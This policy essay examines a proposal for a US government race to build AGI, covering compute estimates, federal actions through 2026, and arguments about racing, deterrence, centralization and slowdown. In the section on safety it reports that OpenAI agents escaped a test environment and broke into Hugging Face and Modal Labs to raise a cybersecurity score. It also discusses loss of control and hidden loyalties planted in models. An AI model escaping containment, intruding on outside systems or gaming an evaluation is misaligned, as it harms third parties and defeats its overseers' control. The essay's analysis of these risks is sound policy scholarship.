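Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could support. A training run is the process that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. They started from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP that NASA received at the height of the Apollo program. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumed that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. Running all the chips bought for 100 days, at 40 percent of their capacity, would give about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP was half of NASA's, and a budget of that size would support half as many operations.

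A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 500 times as large as the largest run as of mid-2025. It would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. They thought new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government used its emergency powers to prioritize the necessary orders.

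These figures describe how much computing a project could buy, not how capable the resulting model would be. Berg and Ho assumed political support and ample money, and warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. They also warned that such a large training run would first require a series of smaller experiments, which would take time regardless of spending.

Much of the estimated gain would come from pooling American companies' computing power. Nvidia's American sales were already on course for about $230 billion a year, so a national project at Apollo's scale would have spent roughly what private buyers were going to spend anyway. Merging the companies' computing power would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have, and bring progress forward by about a year. But the Commission asked for contracts with "leading" companies,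 not a merger, so the computing power might remain as divided as before.

Contracts can still change who is in charge. In an online discussion of the proposal, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one participant foresaw a "soft nationalization" in which the government would supply a large share of the leading labs' revenue. The recommendation allows this, and it also allows an outcome the participant considered worse, in which the government picks one lab for a political reason, gives it a great deal of money under a vague contract and hardly supervises it.

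Spending totals also leave out what only a government can do. Companies need government permits to build power plants, however much they can spend. They can hire guards and security engineers, but they don't have the intelligence agencies' knowledge of who is trying to steal their technology. Competing companies may also need the government's help to share chips or agree on common security rules, partly because antitrust law makes such deals risky. So it is quite plausible that American companies need federal help to keep their lead. Congress could provide most of that help through ordinary energy and security laws, without founding a program to acquire AGI.

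### What the government has done since

Two months after the Commission's report, President Trump announced the Stargate venture at the White House. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX planned to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers for OpenAI over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, almost exactly the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Stargate resembles the Manhattan Project in its scale and its use of industrial companies, but private investors finance it and the government doesn't own the result. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity.

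In his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal program led by the Energy Department, Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the program aims to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The $5 billion is about 4 percent of $128 billion, or two and a half days of the four companies' capital spending.

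In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The name suggests more ambition than it should, because an executive order had replaced the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" only days earlier (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The force has four leaders but no budget or statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). One leader, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies he would have to coordinate with.

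Congress has paid some attention to AGI in its annual defense authorization acts, which set policy for the military. The act for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, with AGI as one of its subjects. A committee to study AGI falls far short of the Commission's proposal for a program to race to acquire it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next act, but the two chambers had not agreed on a final text. Two years after the recommendation, Congress does not appear to have created or funded any program that meets it.

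## Whether a race would be safe or stable

The Commission's fifth premise is that coming second would be worse than the dangers of racing. Axios asked Michael Kuiken about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. He granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" but added, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Randall Schriver, asked about regulation, said he was not yet worried and would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead."

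Kuiken's answer makes sense if AGI does what its owner wants. If nobody can control it, who built it matters much less, because an American system could harm Americans as badly as a Chinese one. American developers may be more likely to keep control, as Kuiken could reply, but that would depend on how the program handled safety, which the recommendation doesn't mention.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company paused its model training. Nobody was hurt, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic,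 worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The incident shows that a leading American company, and a likely candidate for the Commission's contracts, had failed to contain the systems it already had, though it doesn't prove that people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

### The Manhattan trap

A month after the Commission's report, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) argued that the assumptions used to justify a race imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman accepted, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

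If China's leaders expected an American project to leave them defenseless, they would have a strong reason to attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons they might not. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to beat it. The United States might keep the project secret, but the data centers would probably be too big to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Preventing China from stealing the work would protect the American lead, but it would also make force more tempting.

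The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. China's AI would be improving too, so an American system could gain a decisive advantage only by improving extremely fast. Researchers would then have very little time to adapt their safeguards to each new version. Losing control would also be especially dangerous because the system could defeat any army.

The Commission asked for AGI rather than superintelligence, and a defender could argue that this makes a race less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman agree that countries might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout their economies, in which case being first would matter less and nobody would have much reason to fight over it. But that would also weaken the case for racing. It is hard to see how AGI could cause the "perpetual strategic disadvantage" that Kuiken feared without badly frightening whichever country was behind.

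Katzke and Futerman also describe a case, much like Kuiken's reasoning but with numbers, in which a rational government would race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as loss of control, racing halves the risk of the worst outcome from 20 percent to 10 percent.

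The result depends heavily on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Restraint would then carry a 2 percent chance of loss of control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Racing is better only if Chinese dominance is at least 44 percent as bad as loss of control, because 2 + 18 × 0.44 is about 10. Anyone who thinks loss of control could kill everybody would find that hard to accept. The example also assumes that racing doesn't raise the 10 percent risk of losing control.

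The leaders of the wartime project were much less tolerant of this kind of risk. Some of their scientists feared that the first bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of this. A ten percent chance is about 33,000 times higher.

Katzke and Futerman's way out is an agreement that neither country builds superintelligence. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other side is restrained too. Their illustrative payoffs look like this, with higher numbers better:

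| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If Washington believes China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

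The low threshold comes from the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure that China wouldn't race. If it were above 10, each country would race whatever the other did, as in the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman consider a lone victory nearly worthless because they expect it to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy. Kuiken would presumably choose a much higher payoff, and the model provides no way to tell who is right.

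They are also optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to look different enough from civilian AI that inspectors could check for one without learning military secrets. This seems doubtful in 2026, when the companies that sell AI to the public also use it to build their next models.

### Whether rivals would stand by

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, start from a more hawkish position but reach a similar view of the race. They want the United States to compete with China by making more of its own chips and adopting AI in its armed forces. But they criticize the Commission by name for proposing what they call a bid for "strategic monopoly".

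Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would lose if the United States built superintelligence, whether or not the United States could control it. A controlled system would leave China at the mercy of the United States, and an uncontrolled one would endanger China along with everyone else. China therefore has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a very large project is hard to hide or protect. A government that understands this should expect its own bid to fail and so not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. To keep it stable, they want governments to state clearly what they would tolerate and to allow inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services.

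Their description of the proposal is partly unfair. They imagine a compound in the American desert where top researchers work on superintelligence, which sounds like Aschenbrenner's secure site, but the Commission's text describes nothing like it. Work contracted to several companies and spread over many data centers would be a less obvious target. It might also alarm Beijing less, although a law announcing a race would undo some of that.

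Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who also oppose racing, give a better reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that either country would start a preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the program, and both countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote in March 2025 that companies were already running several "AI Manhattan Projects", and China does not seem to have tried to disable them. But Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip plants more likely to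 end in war.

Deterrence could also fail to keep the peace. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), see some promise in it but expect it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. They warn that if projects became very hard to sabotage quietly, the only deterrent left would be the threat of a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect a hostile reaction to a race, but weaker reason to expect that reaction to keep anyone safe.

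They don't think a voluntary moratorium would work either. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman disagree because they think countries could verify compliance well enough.

### One project or several

A race could also destroy the American democracy it is meant to protect from China. Whoever controlled a system that could overpower foreign armies would have the same advantage over other Americans, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely.

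How likely this is depends partly on how many projects there are. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, takes up the question. They find several points in favor of centralizing:

- With no American competitors, a single project would have less reason to cut corners on safety.
- It would probably have better security, with government help and fewer systems to protect, so terrorists or small hostile states would find it harder to steal the model.
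- Pooling the companies' chips could increase the lead over China, and the project could use the extra time to pause.

But competitors have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they want to sell their best systems widely, so more people can use advanced AI. A single project could keep its best system to itself. Insiders could also more easily give that system a hidden loyalty to themselves, because fewer outside experts could detect it. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly for these reasons, but its researchers stress how uncertain they are.

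Congress could design the project better by letting many companies adapt the model and sell access to it, or by limiting what the project may do with its money and influence. The note accepts that this would help, but warns that a project that had become powerful enough could ignore limits set by policy. Companies in a competitive market, by contrast, have to sell their products to survive.

It is unclear how far the objection applies to the Commission's proposal, because the text allows anything from one contract to a dozen. A program with several contractors would avoid much of the problem but lose most of the benefits of centralizing. Power might also become concentrated without a federal program, if one company pulled far enough ahead.

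### When a lead buys caution

The best argument for racing on safety grounds is that a country far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner argued in "Situational Awareness" that the United States could give up part of a secure lead, if necessary, to get safety right, but that without one, any pause would hand the lead to China. Amodei gave rough numbers in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, suggesting that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety. This argument accounts for the risk of loss of control and still supports speed, so it is a better defense of the fifth premise than the one the commissioners gave.

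Whether a federal program would give the United States enough time to make its AI safe depends on how China responds. Suppose that at their present speeds the United States will build a dangerously capable AI in 24 months and China in 30. Making such a system safe takes nine months, the work can begin only once the system exists, and the United States will do it only while it is ahead. A federal program that brought the American date forward by six months would extend the lead from six months to twelve, which is enough time for the safety work unless China speeds up by more than three months in response.

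| Case | US builds it (month) | China builds it (month) | US lead (months) | Time for nine months of safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 24 | 30 | 6 | No |
| Program, and China carries on as before | 18 | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Program, and China speeds up by 3 months | 18 | 27 | 9 | Barely |
| Program, and China speeds up by 8 months | 18 | 22 | 4 | No |
| Program, and China steals the model a month later | 18 | 19 | 1 | No |
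| No program, but export controls delay China by 3 months | 24 | 33 | 9 | Barely |

The US lead over China has to grow by three months for the safety work to fit. The program saves the United States six months, so the lead grows enough only if China speeds up by three months or less. If China speeds up by more than six months, the US lead will be shorter than it would have been without the program, and everyone will also have less time to prepare.

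Researchers at Forethought expect that centralizing AGI development would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal the model. They add that a country that had justified its program as a race against China might find it politically difficult to pause when it needed to, even with a comfortable lead. There is no firm evidence of how much China would speed up. But China was probably not racing in 2024, so it had plenty of room to speed up, and a public American race would give it a good reason to do so.

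Even in the most favorable case, with a 12-month lead, the United States finishes its safety work in month 27, and three months later China has its own system, which may not be safe. The United States would then have to persuade China to do the same work, share its methods with China, or use its own AI for protection. The export controls in the last row lengthen the lead without bringing the danger closer, although China could respond to them by speeding up as well.

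### Proposals to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people at the companies the Commission wanted to fund were asking for a way to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including some senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints much of the text. The signatories feared that automated research could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Much like Katzke and Futerman, they treated competition with China as a shared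 problem that better ways to check on one another could ease.

Amodei wanted to go further but keep the American lead. In September he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and that democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI. He suggested, for example, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

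So Amodei accepts much of the fifth premise but disagrees about the speed. His plan uses the lead as Aschenbrenner intended, but the lead may not allow for much waiting. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if China didn't wait too. This helps explain why Amodei supports both safety talks with China and continued export controls on chips.

The Chinese government objected to the combination. In September its commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Such public complaints are partly bargaining. Still, if Beijing sees a plan to slow down as a bid for supremacy, it would probably see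 a program "dedicated to racing" the same way.

On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, a different concern from Kuiken's comparison of American and Chinese control. But the limits would restrain Chinese companies only if those companies joined the agreement, and an American lab that kept to them might fall behind one that didn't.

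The Trump administration was less worried. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, told CBS News for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fears were "becoming a panic", and he left safety to the developers. Axios reported in December that Sacks had since dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. That charge concerns competition between American companies. On competition with China, Trump had said in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote.

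Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Sacks's suspicion, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that the race was dangerous, but didn't want the industry to police itself. Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed the September essay, but by December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A leading company can profit from rules that hold every company to the same speed, which is a good reason for Congress to write the rules itself. But that doesn't affect whether the danger is real, and the employees who signed the July letter work for competing companies.
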